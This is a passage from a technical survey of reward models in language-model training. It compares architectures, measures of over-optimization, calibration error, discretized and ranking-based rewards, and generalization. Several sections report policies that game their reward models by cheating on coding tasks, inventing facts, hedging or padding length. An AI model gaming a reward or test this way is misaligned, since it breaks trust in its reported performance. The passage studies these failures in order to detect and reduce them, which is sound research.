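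### Choosing a clock

The speed of exploitation can be measured against KL divergence, training steps, reward gained or the computation spent on judging, and the choice can reverse a result. Suppose X and Y are the reward models with β = 0.4 and β = 0.5 from the table above. X gives a stronger training signal, so d grows by 0.05 per step with X and by 0.02 with Y. X also takes four times as much computation to run per step. In the next table, training with Y stops after 200 steps, and training with X stops at the equivalent point on three of these measures.

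| Held equal | Steps with X | KL with X | Gold reward with X | Gold reward with Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 80 | 16 | 1.78 | 1.23 |
| Training steps | 200 | 100 | 0.79 | 1.23 |
| Judge computation | 50 | 6.25 | 1.58 | 1.23 |

X does better than Y at equal KL but worse at equal steps. The policy begins to over-optimize X at a larger KL than Y but after fewer steps, with X peaking at about step 90 and Y at about step 136. At equal computation, X does better again, partly because it needs more computation and so training has to stop early.

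KL divergence is the best main measure of how far a policy has been optimized when the starting policy and the training algorithm are the same. It works poorly for comparing algorithms, since reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for a similar gain. Even within one algorithm, a policy can change a lot without affecting either reward, or change slightly and perform much worse. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), which trained a legal reasoning model with GRPO, the logged KL rose only from about 0.001 to 0.007 between steps 15 and 45, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions dropped from 50% to 33%. Logged KL also needs to be labeled as either an average per token or a total for the response. For a 300-token response, the average is 300 times smaller than the total, and the formulas above use the total.

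Training steps are easier to count, but the number before exploitation begins depends on everything that affects the speed of learning. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied policies that could cheat on programming tasks, and defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the responses cheated. Onset changed with the learning rate, the number of responses per prompt and the order of the prompts, and it varied between repeats of the same run. When Deng and colleagues used five runs of each training setup to predict the median onset in five further runs, the average error was 24%, and the rank correlation across eight setups was only 0.67. The rewards came from programs rather than learned models, but training is random with both, so one run per architecture is too few to establish a modest difference in onset.

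Measured reward has the advantage of being the quantity the optimizer maximizes. When Gao, Schulman and Hilton plotted gold reward against measured reward, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike than when they plotted it against KL divergence. However, measured reward is hard to compare between architectures, because one point of a pointwise score, one point of probability and one point of cosine similarity are different units. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that changing the units of the reward changes its gap from true quality. Standardizing the scores helps, but a probability already close to 1 can barely rise even if the policy keeps changing.

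The amount of computation a judge uses matters most to someone with a fixed budget. A verifier that averages 32 rationales per response may be worth the extra computation, but comparing reward models at the same number of steps would not account for it.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) shows how much the stopping point can affect a comparison of reward models. Raychev and colleagues trained one policy with a reasoning judge that had been trained for the task, and another with the same judge off the shelf. They gave both policies Elo ratings based on a gold judge's pairwise verdicts, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The policy trained with the specially trained judge had the higher peak, 803 against 542, and still led at step 450, by 577 to 414. Ten steps later it trailed by 501 to 542. A swing that large in ten steps, in a single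 pair of runs, is probably mostly noise, but a paper that reported only step 460 would have ranked the off-the-shelf judge higher.

The measured onset of exploitation can also depend on how onset is defined. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), the share of solutions that passed the gold test peaked near step 100, but sustained cheating began only around step 164. Between those steps, more and more solutions satisfied the training reward while only partly meeting the gold standard. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines onset by both a gap between the rewards and frequent shortcuts among high-scoring responses. It applies 12 pairs of thresholds and reports the range of onset steps along with the most common one, which seems more honest than reporting a single step.

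### What a fair comparison holds fixed

| Hold fixed | What could otherwise look like an effect of architecture |
|---|---|
| Base model | Different pretraining leads to different errors |
| Size | Larger reward models tolerate more optimization |
| Preference data | More pairs reduce exploitation, and different pairs teach different biases |
| Access to a reference answer | A reward model with the answer can catch errors that others can't |
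| Training algorithm, including the starting policy, prompts and KL penalty | The policy moves at a different speed or finds different errors |
| Conversion of output to reward | The same ranking produces different advantages |

If two reward models differ in both architecture and base model, a difference in how policies exploit them may come from the base model. Wang and colleagues trained policies against two pointwise models, one built from Qwen3 and one from Llama 3.2. Both learned from the same pool of pairs and had a held-out accuracy of 79.8%. Policies trained against the Qwen model invented details about nonexistent studies, towns and companies in 97% to 100% of tests. Policies trained against the Llama model left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead.

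The starting policy also made a difference. Policies built from Llama ended with capture indices of 0.61 and 0.66, and those built from Qwen with 0.41 and 0.43. Wang and colleagues think this is because the weaker Llama policies had less real quality to gain. Reward models that shared a base model with the policy scored its responses about 0.1 standard deviations too high, but the policy didn't exploit them any more as a result.

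To match the accuracy of the two reward models, Wang and colleagues had to train the Qwen model on only 3,000 pairs instead of 20,000. Anyone comparing architectures must also choose between matching the data and matching the accuracy. Training on equal data tests which design makes better use of the data, though part of any advantage may come from higher accuracy. If accuracy is matched instead, the experiment tests whether one design is easier to exploit than another that is equally accurate on held-out pairs. Someone choosing a reward model mostly needs the equal-data result, while explaining why architecture matters requires both.

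Some of the factors in the table can't be removed from a design. An embedding-similarity reward needs a reference answer to compare the response with, and a pairwise cross-encoder needs a second response. One can control for these factors by showing the reference answer to the pointwise model too, or by turning its scores into win-rate rewards so that both models use the same conversion. If most of the difference between the models then disappears, it came from the reference or the conversion.

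Reward scale also affects how strongly the KL penalty restrains the policy. Under a fixed penalty, doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving the penalty. The same penalty setting therefore restrains the policy differently when the reward is a probability between 0 and 1 than when it is an unbounded score. GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes much of this difference but creates distortions of its own, as the earlier examples showed. Trying several penalty strengths for each reward model is safer than picking one for all.

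### When the gold judge is wrong

A gold judge is itself a learned model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton acknowledged that their experiment measures the gap between a small reward model and the gold judge, but not the gap between the gold judge and what people want. If both models overrate confident writing, a policy can exploit that error, and the experiment would record the higher gold reward as an improvement.

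The gold judge is protected from exploitation mainly because no policy is optimized against it. Wang and colleagues used Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as one of the two gold models they averaged, but when Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 policies against the same model, the policies doubled the length of their responses. The protection is incomplete because text that exploits the training reward may also earn an undeservedly high score from the gold judge, as happened in one run with language-model judges.

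The two gold models agreed on 91.4% of a set of test pairs, and judges from two other model families agreed with their average on 85% to 87%. This agreement is reassuring for those pairs, but it can fall as the policy's writing changes. Raychev and colleagues found that their gold judge matched 79% of the preferences implied by readers' votes on human-written stories, but they had no such votes on the stories their policies wrote.

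A gold judge may also favor candidates that resemble it. Raychev and colleagues used a non-reasoning Qwen3 model as their gold judge, and it put policies trained by non-reasoning Qwen3 judges ahead at their peak in seven of eight settings. When a second judge compared the best outputs from two of those settings, the same policies won only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is compatible with no difference. The second judge was another non-reasoning Qwen3 model, so this check was not fully independent.

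A gold judge that scores one response at a time is also a problem for comparing architectures. Its preferences can never be cyclic (A over B, B over C, and C over A), so a pointwise reward model can represent them fully. Human preferences may be cyclic, but a pairwise model's ability to represent such cycles would give it no advantage in this experiment. A better test would add a gold judge that reads both responses. It would also have people compare responses from a few points before and after the apparent peak, without knowing which reward model or training step produced them.

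## Checking whether a reward model's scores are calibrated

A calibration check requires only a set of labeled responses, whereas a gold-judge experiment requires a training run for every candidate reward model. Accuracy on held-out pairs depends on which response scores higher, while calibration also depends on how far apart the scores are. Those distances help determine how strongly training pushes the policy.

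### What to compare with what

A reward model is calibrated if the outcomes it predicts with 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. The test for this is different for each kind of output.

| Output | Prediction to test | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise score | σ(score gap) for two responses to one prompt | How often people prefer the higher-scoring response |
| Pairwise probability | The average over both orders | How often people prefer that response |
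| Cosine similarity | None, until the developer chooses a target | For example, human ratings of similarity or correctness |
| Probability of "Yes" | The probability itself | The share of such responses that are correct |
| Written score | The score, such as 7 out of 10 | The average human rating of responses with that score |

A single pointwise score does not belong in this table because, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, it is not the probability that a response is correct.

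### Building a reliability table

Suppose people have labeled 500 pairs of responses and a pointwise model has scored them. Grouping the pairs by score gap gives a reliability table, here with invented numbers:

| Score gap | Pairs | Predicted preference for the higher-scoring response | Observed preference | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.5 | 200 | 62% | 58% | 4 points |
| About 1 | 150 | 73% | 66% | 7 points |
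| About 2 | 100 | 88% | 70% | 18 points |
| About 3 | 50 | 95% | 78% | 17 points |

A gap of 2 implies that people will prefer the higher-scoring response 88% of the time. They prefer it in 70 of the 100 pairs, so the model is overconfident by 18 points. The usual summary of such a table is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which averages the differences and gives each row a weight equal to its share of the pairs:

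ECE = (200 × 4 + 150 × 7 + 100 × 18 + 50 × 17) / 500 = 9 points

The 95% confidence interval around 70 out of 100 runs from about 61% to 79%, so sampling error can't plausibly explain the 18-point difference, but it could explain the 4-point one in the first row. ECE counts differences in both directions as errors, so even a perfectly calibrated model gets a positive ECE on a small sample.

A dataset that always lists the preferred response first can ruin the test, because the first response then wins 100% of the time, whatever the model predicts. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for evaluating uncertainty in reward models, avoids this by including each pair twice, in both orders and with opposite labels. Counting how often the higher-scoring response wins, as in the table, also solves the problem.

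This overconfidence is easy to correct. Dividing every score by 2 reduces the ECE to about 3 points and leaves the winner of every comparison unchanged. This method is called temperature scaling. A related method, Platt scaling, also fits an offset. The developer should fit the correction on one set of pairs and test it on another.

A good average can hide errors that cancel out. If a model predicts 80% for a group of pairs, and the true rates are 90% on coding prompts and 70% on chat prompts, the combined row looks perfectly calibrated. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar point about rankings: a model whose full probability distribution over rankings is calibrated is also calibrated on pairs, but the reverse need not hold. In the paper's tests of reward models on RewardBench 2, calibration correlated strongly but not perfectly with accuracy.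 Accuracy is therefore only a rough guide to calibration, and a developer still needs the table.

### Published calibration errors

For pointwise models, *WildReward* (2026) reports an ECE of 2.8 points for a model trained on real user conversations and 8.8 for ArmoRM, another open reward model. The test applied Platt scaling first, so these figures measure the error that remains after correcting the overall scale.

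There appears to be no published calibration figure for a pairwise cross-encoder trained on chat preferences. The nearest result comes from *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), which introduces ForeCritic, a model that helps agents choose between machine-learning programs. ForeCritic's expected calibration error (ECE) on pairs was 2.5 points before any rescaling. It was more than 90% confident on 38% of the pairs and right on 95% of those. Another model, Kev-9B, had an average confidence of 89% but was right on only 54.5% of pairs, for an ECE of 34.5 points. Temperature scaling fixed its calibration but did not improve its accuracy. ECE means little without accuracy, because a model that gave both options in every pair a 50% chance would be well calibrated but useless.

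Generative judges have received more attention. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 general-purpose models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs in which one response is correct and the other is subtly wrong. They measured confidence in three ways: the judge's stated confidence, the share of ten repeated verdicts that agreed, and the probability of the verdict token. The table gives the ECE for four of the judges, in points.

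| Judge | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Agreement of ten verdicts | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 77–85% | 12.1 | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 26.4 | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4o | 50–51% | 39.3 | 47.1 | 45.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 19–23% | 74.2 | 68.9 | 64.6 |

GPT-4o did no better than chance but was still highly confident. Asking it ten times didn't help, because it repeated the same mistakes. These judges had no special training for the task, and the pairs were deliberately hard, so a trained judge would probably err less on ordinary requests.

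Swapping the order of the responses can also reverse a judge's preference while its confidence stays high. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) studied judgments of how relevant texts are to a search. In about 75% of the cases where swapping the order reversed a judge's preference, its confidence exceeded 0.95 in both orders. For such a pair, averaging the probability that one particular text is preferred over both orders would give a value close to 50%.

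Training can improve a judge's calibration. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter judge that reads one response and assigns probabilities to scores from 1 to 9, without reasoning first. Training on preference pairs reduced its ECE from 26.7 points to 10.6, and adding labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to the training data reduced it to 5.2. The test measured calibration on those same three levels, which probably favored the model that had trained on them.

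*What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared cosine similarities from six encoders with human ratings of how similar two sentences are. The encoders ranked the pairs about equally well, but their expected calibration errors (ECEs) ranged from 4.2 to 35.9 points. On a human scale from 0 to 1, a cosine of 0.8 corresponded to a rating of 0.76 with one encoder and 0.19 with another. Fitting an increasing curve to each encoder's scores brought every ECE below 4 points on new pairs from the same benchmark. On two datasets with different rating instructions, the same curves left errors of 6 to 14 points and made calibration worse for the encoder with the best raw scores.

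Those ratings measure similarity, not answer quality, and a response that gets one crucial word wrong can still be very similar to the reference. No study appears to report how well the cosine between a response and a reference answer predicts whether the response is correct or whether people prefer it. The figures for the other designs also come from different tasks and models, so they can't be used to rank the architectures.

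### Scores from different prompts

Bradley–Terry training fixes the gaps between scores for the same prompt but not their overall level. Let x be the prompt and y the response, and add a constant c(x) that can differ from prompt to prompt:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

The loss depends only on the second line, where c(x) has cancelled. For the two responses about stale bread, the loss when the annotator chose A is 0.47 whether the scores are 1.3 and 0.8 or 11.3 and 10.8. The preference data therefore can't determine c(x), which depends on the model's starting weights and how it happens to generalize. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against interpreting raw scores as absolute measures of value.

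The constant matters whenever someone compares scores across prompts. A developer who keeps only training examples that score above 5 might discard every answer about bread and keep every answer about tax law. A falling average score could also just mean that the latest batch contained different prompts.

An offset that differs between prompts can also disrupt training. Suppose a batch contains two prompts, with scores of 1.3 and 0.8 for the first and 11.3 and 10.8 for the second. If the optimizer subtracts the batch mean of 6.05, both responses to the first prompt get large negative values, including the correct one, and both responses to the second get large positive values. The offset's effect averages out over many samples, because the probabilities of all responses to a prompt must sum to one, but it adds a lot of noise. GRPO avoids this by subtracting the mean score for each prompt,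 1.05 or 11.05, which leaves +0.25 and −0.25 for both prompts. Best-of-n is also unaffected, because it only compares responses to the same prompt.

A reward model's scores can differ between prompts by more than a constant offset. *InfAlign* (2024) uses a stricter definition of calibration, in which a response's score should equal its percentile rank among responses from the starting model. It tested a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data by scoring 100 responses to each of ten prompts. For most prompts, the scores clearly deviated from this ideal, and the size of the deviation varied from prompt to prompt.

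Comparing responses to different prompts would help put their scores on a common scale. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, find no theoretical reason to restrict comparisons to a single prompt. They recommend comparing across prompts mainly because the responses tend to differ more in quality, which makes annotators' labels more reliable.

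### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model doesn't need accurate probabilities. If its scores are an increasing function of true quality, the best response still gets the highest score, so optimizing the scores should favor the same response as optimizing true quality. They suggest that calibrated probabilities may be harder to achieve than accurate ranking, and propose training an ordinary classifier instead of a Bradley–Terry model.

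The argument holds for best-of-n, because applying any increasing transformation to the scores leaves the selected response unchanged. It doesn't fully hold for GRPO, because the gaps between scores affect the advantages, as the earlier comparison of raw scores with win rates showed.

Some calibration errors cancel in GRPO because the advantages don't depend on the scale of a group's scores or on their overall level. The correction that reduced the ECE from 9 points to 3 would therefore not affect a GRPO run that uses the raw scores. For the same reason, an encoder whose cosines all lie between 0.8 and 0.9 is not necessarily a worse reward than one that uses the whole range. An error still affects training if it stretches some gaps between scores more than others, or if it favors particular kinds of response.

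*SWE-RM* (2025), which presents a reward model for software agents, treats calibration error as a systematic bias in the training updates and argues that a higher expected calibration error (ECE) usually makes training less stable. But suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 to responses whose true chances of success are 0.7 and 0.4. Its ECE is 20 percentage points, yet the 0.3 gap between the two responses is correct. A high ECE is a useful warning sign even though it doesn't always harm the policy, but a reward model with a low ECE can still be unsafe.

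A reward model may even rank responses in the wrong order. When preferences depend on something the model can't observe, such as who the annotator is, Bradley–Terry training on randomly drawn pairs ranks responses by their average chance of winning, not by their average value to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this, and *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) discusses the proof. Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer A, by 1 unit of value, and 40% strongly prefer B, by 5 units. The reward model ranks A higher, although B is worth 1.4 units more on average. A reliability table would show no problem, because A does win 60% of the time.

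### Differences between equally good responses

Most benchmarks for reward models assume that one response in each comparison is better. Many prompts have several equally good answers, and any consistent difference between their scores gives the policy something to exploit. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, replace accuracy with two measures. Let u be a response's true quality and ε a tolerance below which a score gap counts as a tie:

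discriminative ability = P(r(a) > r(b) + ε, given u(a) > u(b))

specificity = P(|r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε, given u(a) = u(b))

Oversensitivity is how often the reward model separates two equally good responses, and it equals one minus specificity. In one test, the prompt was "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several correct answers because the tournament includes singles and doubles. The table gives seven of these answers, with scores from Skywork V1, an earlier Skywork reward model. The last column shows the result of applying a simplified form of the paper's method, which is described below.

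| Answer | Correct | Score | Discrete reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Yes | −1.3 | 2 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Yes | −1.7 | 2 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Yes | −8.2 | 2 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Yes | −15.4 | 1 |
| Jack Sock | No | −18.8 | 1 |
| Robert Farah | Yes | −19.3 | 1 |
| Martina Hingis | No | −21.9 | 1 |

The reward model scores the answer "Djokovic" 18 points higher than "Farah", though both are correct. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap implies that people would almost certainly prefer "Djokovic". A policy trained on many such prompts could learn to name the most famous person who fits.

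A reward model can rank every better response above every worse one and still score equally good responses differently. Viswanathan and colleagues analyze a reward equal to true quality plus an error of up to half a quality step in either direction. These errors are too small to reverse a ranking, so discriminative ability is perfect at zero tolerance. But with a tolerance of a tenth of a step, specificity is 19%, meaning that only 19% of equally good pairs get scores within that tolerance of each other. If the errors depend on a feature such as length or tone, the policy can learn that feature, perhaps more easily than the task. This refines Razin and colleagues' finding that a useful reward model must spread its scores out, because spread helps only when responses differ in quality and is harmful when they are equally good.

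Their remedy, discretizing, gives similar scores the same reward. The reward model scores each response four times with dropout, which randomly switches off 2% of its internal values, and the variation between runs is used to estimate the score's uncertainty. The method then calculates the probability that two responses' scores differ by less than a chosen amount, which was 10 for Skywork. Responses share a cluster only if this probability is high for every pair in it. The method orders the clusters by average score and gives them consecutive whole numbers as rewards. The last column of the table applies the cutoff of 10 without accounting for uncertainty. Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh now tie, but Cabal and Farah tie with two wrong answers, because discretizing can't correct an error as large as the real difference in quality.

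On the RewardBench 2 subset with several correct answers per prompt, discretizing raised Skywork V1's specificity from 42% to 53% and reduced its discriminative ability from 99% to 97%. For another reward model, GRM, specificity rose from 41% to 79%, but discriminative ability fell from 97% to 83%.

Viswanathan and colleagues tested exploitation directly in a controlled experiment. They trained a reward model on preference data in which 80% of the pairs favored following instructions and 20% favored hedging words such as "possibly". With the raw reward, the policy first got better at the task, then got worse as it filled its responses with hedges. For example, it said the answer to a riddle was a casino, possibly a nightclub, but likely a casino. With the discretized reward, the policy hedged less and kept its performance on the task. Both runs used the same reward model, so discretizing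 the reward caused the difference. Clipping the most extreme scores, a simpler alternative, failed badly in this setting.

They then ran GRPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four existing reward models and two KL penalties, repeating each run three times. Discretizing the rewards improved the score by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons on instruction-following and math benchmarks, and made no clear difference in the other 14. With GRM and the weaker penalty, the MATH score was 39.5 with raw rewards and 45.9 with discrete ones. The untrained model scored 47.2, so training still lowered the score, but by less with discrete rewards. One discretized run with Skywork V2 collapsed, which pulled the average down from 51.6 to 33.4. They don't count this as a clear loss because the three runs varied so much. With only three runs, though, a real disadvantage could easily go unnoticed.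 Discretizing also made training about 15% slower.

### Turning written verdicts into rewards

A generative judge can reliably choose the better response and still produce poor rewards. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a scalar reward model and a generative one from the same Llama model on the same preference labels. The generative model also learned from the annotators' written explanations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the output's form. The generative model was clearly better at ranking pairs on two benchmarks, but only slightly better as a source of reward.

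The generative model compared each response with a reference, the policy's most likely response, and the reward was the probability of the token naming the response being scored as better. This probability tends to collapse towards 0 or 1 when the model writes out its reasoning first. Once the reasoning has led to the conclusion that a response is better, the next token is almost certain, even if different reasoning would have led to the opposite verdict. The probability then mostly reflects whether the verdict matches the reasoning, not how likely people are to agree with it. A response that narrowly beats the reference might get 0.998, and one that easily beats it might get 0.999.

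Token probabilities don't always collapse toward 100% when a model reasons before it answers. In Tian and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-R1-0528, which reasons first, had an ECE of 6.8 points at 78% accuracy, so its average token probability was at most about 85%.

Ranking-based reward construction (RRC) discards the probabilities and counts wins. One version compares the responses in a group with each other, which gives the win-rate reward described earlier, up to a constant factor. The other version compares each response with a fixed set of "anchor" responses from a reference policy, which needs fewer comparisons for large groups. Either version can use the majority verdict from eight repeated judgments, and the first can also resolve cycles by prioritizing the verdicts with the most votes. Wang and colleagues trained the same starting policy with GRPO on each reward. The table gives the results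 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval2 for policies that reason before responding.

| Reward | 3-billion-parameter reward model | 8-billion-parameter reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar score | 30.5% | 33.2% |
| Verdict probability after reasoning | 31.4% | 35.8% |
| Verdict probability without reasoning | 32.4% | 35.1% |
| Wins within the group | 36.4% | 38.7% |
| Wins against anchors | 35.8% | 39.4% |
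| Wins against anchors, eight votes | 37.5% | 41.3% |

With the larger reward model, ranking raised the score from 35.8% to 41.3%. Of those 5.5 points, 3.6 came from replacing probabilities with wins against anchors, and 1.9 came from the extra votes. Collapse may not fully explain the weak results with probabilities, since removing the reasoning barely changed them, though the judge may also have become less accurate without it. The main experiments didn't convert the scalar model's scores into wins, so they don't show whether ranking helps generative models in particular or would help any reward model.

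AlpacaEval2 measures the quality of the trained policy, not how much the policy exploits the reward model. The results don't compare measured reward with a gold judge's scores during training, so ranking may have delayed over-optimization or helped the policy learn more in the same number of steps.

Counting wins also conflicts with the case for discretizing. If four responses are equally good but the judge slightly favors longer ones, forcing it to pick a winner in each pair gives them 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, the same rewards that four responses of very different quality would get. Repeated voting makes this worse because it turns a slight but consistent bias into a reliable win. Letting the judge declare ties would reduce the problem if it can recognize when responses are equally good.

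## Checking a reward model on responses unlike its training data

A reward model can be accurate and well calibrated on held-out pairs and still fail during policy training, because held-out pairs usually come from the same source as the reward model's training data. The responses it scores later may express familiar content in new words or concern a new subject, such as code when the preference data was all chat. The policy's writing also changes during training. A developer can test the reward model on new wording and new subjects with fixed sets of responses before policy training starts, but testing it on the changes in the policy's writing requires samples from a policy in training.

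### Two ways to read a reward from the same model

The cleanest comparison of architectures under new wording and new subjects comes from Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They compared standard pointwise models, which they call explicit, with implicit ones, whose reward for response y to prompt x is

r = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

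Here π is the language model in training, and π_ref is a frozen copy from before training. An implicit reward model gives a high reward to responses that training has made more likely. DPO's loss contains this reward, so every policy trained with DPO is also an implicit reward model.

Both kinds of reward model started from the same language model and were trained on the same pairs with the same Bradley–Terry loss, differing only in how the reward was read out. Razin and colleagues repeated the comparison with six instruction-tuned starting models (Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-1.5B and 3B, Llama-3.2-1B and 3B, and Llama-3.1-8B) and ran each three times. They trained one set of reward models on 2,000 chat pairs and another on 1,000 math pairs. Both kinds ranked over 99% of their training pairs correctly, so neither had the advantage of a better fit to the data.

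The researchers tested the chat models on new wording by having GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French or Spanish. For the math models, they counted a second math benchmark as new wording. The table gives average accuracy and includes a generative model that uses the probability of "Yes" as its reward.

| Training data | Test responses | Explicit | Probability of "Yes" | Implicit |
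|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same source | 75.2% | 71.4% | 64.6% |
| Chat | New wording | 66.5% | 66.6% | 60.2% |
| Chat | New subject | 62.1% | 61.6% | 72.0% |
| Math | Same source | 97.1% | 97.9% | 97.2% |
| Math | New wording | 98.8% | 91.8% | 51.5% |
| Math | New subject | 50.5% | 56.3% | 51.7% |

On paraphrased chat responses, the explicit model did better in all 18 comparisons. Explicit models still lost about nine points when the wording changed, so they are only relatively robust.

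The implicit models' ten-point lead on new subjects did not appear on every benchmark. After training on chat, the implicit models led by 22 points on one math benchmark and by 8 on code, but tied with the explicit models on another math benchmark. After training on math, both kinds scored close to chance on chat, and the implicit models again led on code. Razin and colleagues do not establish why the implicit models led.

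### Why implicit models fail on new wording

Their explanation for the failure on new wording follows what a single training step does to the reward of a response outside the training data. To keep the mathematics manageable, they freeze the hidden states and update only the final layer. For an explicit model,

change in reward ∝ h_new · (h_chosen − h_rejected)

The new response gains reward if its hidden state is more closely aligned with the chosen response's than with the rejected one's. Hidden states tend to encode meaning, so a paraphrase of the chosen response should gain reward even if the two share no words.

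For an implicit model, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new response and one from a training response. Each term multiplies the similarity of two hidden states by a coefficient between −2 and 2. For the chosen response, the coefficient is positive when the two tokens are identical. It can be negative when they differ, most likely when each token would have been a probable choice in the other's place, as is often the case with synonyms.

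To illustrate the effect, suppose a model that gives one-word answers starts with the probabilities below, and a training pair favors "yes" over "no". The training step raises the raw score of "yes" by 0.1 and lowers that of "no" by 0.1. Because the probabilities must sum to one, those of the other words change too.

| Answer | Starting probability | Change in log probability |
|---|---|---|
| yes | 40% | +0.08 |
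| sure | 30% | −0.02 |
| no | 20% | −0.12 |
| nope | 10% | −0.02 |

Razin and colleagues prove that when training responses are one token long and hidden states are frozen, an implicit reward model stays at 50% accuracy on pairs of tokens it has not trained on. For example, "sure" loses reward during training, although it means the same as "yes", and it gets the same reward as "nope" however long training lasts. An explicit reward model can rank such pairs correctly if the hidden states separate good answers from bad ones.

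An implicit model can do worse than chance on longer responses. In a controlled experiment, four small language models learned to prefer sentences expressing agreement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", over ones expressing disagreement, such as "My judgement: no". The researchers then tested them on rewordings such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". Explicit models ranked every pair correctly. Implicit models ranked about 2% correctly, so training had reversed their preference on the new sentences.

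Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model can learn to recognize correct responses without learning to write them. This counts against a rival explanation, that implicit models have a harder task because they reward a correct response by making it more likely. If that meant they had to learn to write correct responses, the task could be much harder than recognizing them. But an implicit model can score every correct response higher than every incorrect one by a margin δ while the total probability of correct responses grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). If δ equals β, that factor is about 2.7. A model that started out writing a correct response once in a million attempts could then recognize all correct responses and still write one less than three times in a million.

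They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. After training on 1,000 ten-point networks, implicit models built from Pythia-1B picked the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for explicit models. When asked to write routes themselves, the implicit models produced none that were valid. Further tests with Llama-3.1-8B made two other explanations unlikely, because the gap between implicit and explicit models remained when the explicit model averaged the hidden states of all the response's tokens, and when the implicit model dropped its frozen copy.

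The generative model in the table behaves much like the explicit one. It judges one response at a time without writing any reasoning, and it also depends mainly on the hidden state at the end of its input. This makes it almost a linear head, so one would expect the two models to behave alike. The comparison is less controlled because the generative model was trained with a different loss, but it suggests that the weakness comes from scoring a response by the probabilities of its own tokens, not from using a language model's output layer.

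Razin and colleagues measured accuracy and did not train policies against these models. Still, a reward that depends on particular words looks easy to exploit, since a policy can readily change its phrasing.

In contrast, *RM-Bench* (2024), an earlier benchmark of nearly 40 reward models, found that implicit models trained with DPO did better than their explicit counterparts. Public models differ in their data and starting points, so the controlled experiment is better evidence about architecture. *RM-Bench* also found that a leading explicit model from Skywork was right only 46.6% of the time when style conflicted with substance, which is worse than guessing. A reward model that is robust to paraphrase can therefore still be misled by style.

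### Whether generative models generalize better

In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) trained several reward model designs from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same chat preferences. On held-out pairs from the same source, a pointwise model, a pairwise cross-encoder and a generative model that gave its verdict immediately all scored 73–74%. A generative model that reasoned before giving its verdict scored 73.9%. The researchers trained it by sampling rationales from the model and using DPO to favor those that led to the correct verdict. Training the model to imitate the successful rationales instead gave 67.4%, no better than the untrained model.

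On pairs from other sources, the trained generative models beat the pointwise model by 10–45%. Much of this advantage probably came from the starting model. Before any training, Llama scored 75.2% on RewardBench when it reasoned first, and training added only 2–6% on pairs from other sources. A pointwise model's linear head starts untrained.

*GRAM* found a similar pattern after training scalar and generative models on 40,000 and on 400,000 pairs. The scalar model was better on new pairs from the same source, and the generative model was better on RewardBench. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) also found that a scalar model fitted its training distribution better than a generative one but generalized worse to other benchmarks. That paper's best results came from LatentRM, which combines generated reasoning with a scalar reward and scored 82.8% on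 *RM-Bench*. This suggests that a model can output a scalar reward and still generalize well if it reasons first.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the output's form. Mahan and colleagues' generative models read both responses together, and their reported scores are majority votes over 32 samples, while the pointwise model reads one response at a time and scores it once. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the generative model read one response and didn't reason, and it had no consistent advantage over the explicit model. Reading both responses, reasoning, or both may therefore matter more than giving the verdict in words.

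Scalar and generative reward models can also differ in their starting model. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) built its scalar models from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, but attempts to train a generative model from it failed, so for the generative one the team switched to a 49-billion-parameter model that already reasoned before answering. A generative reward model seems to need a starting model that can reason well.

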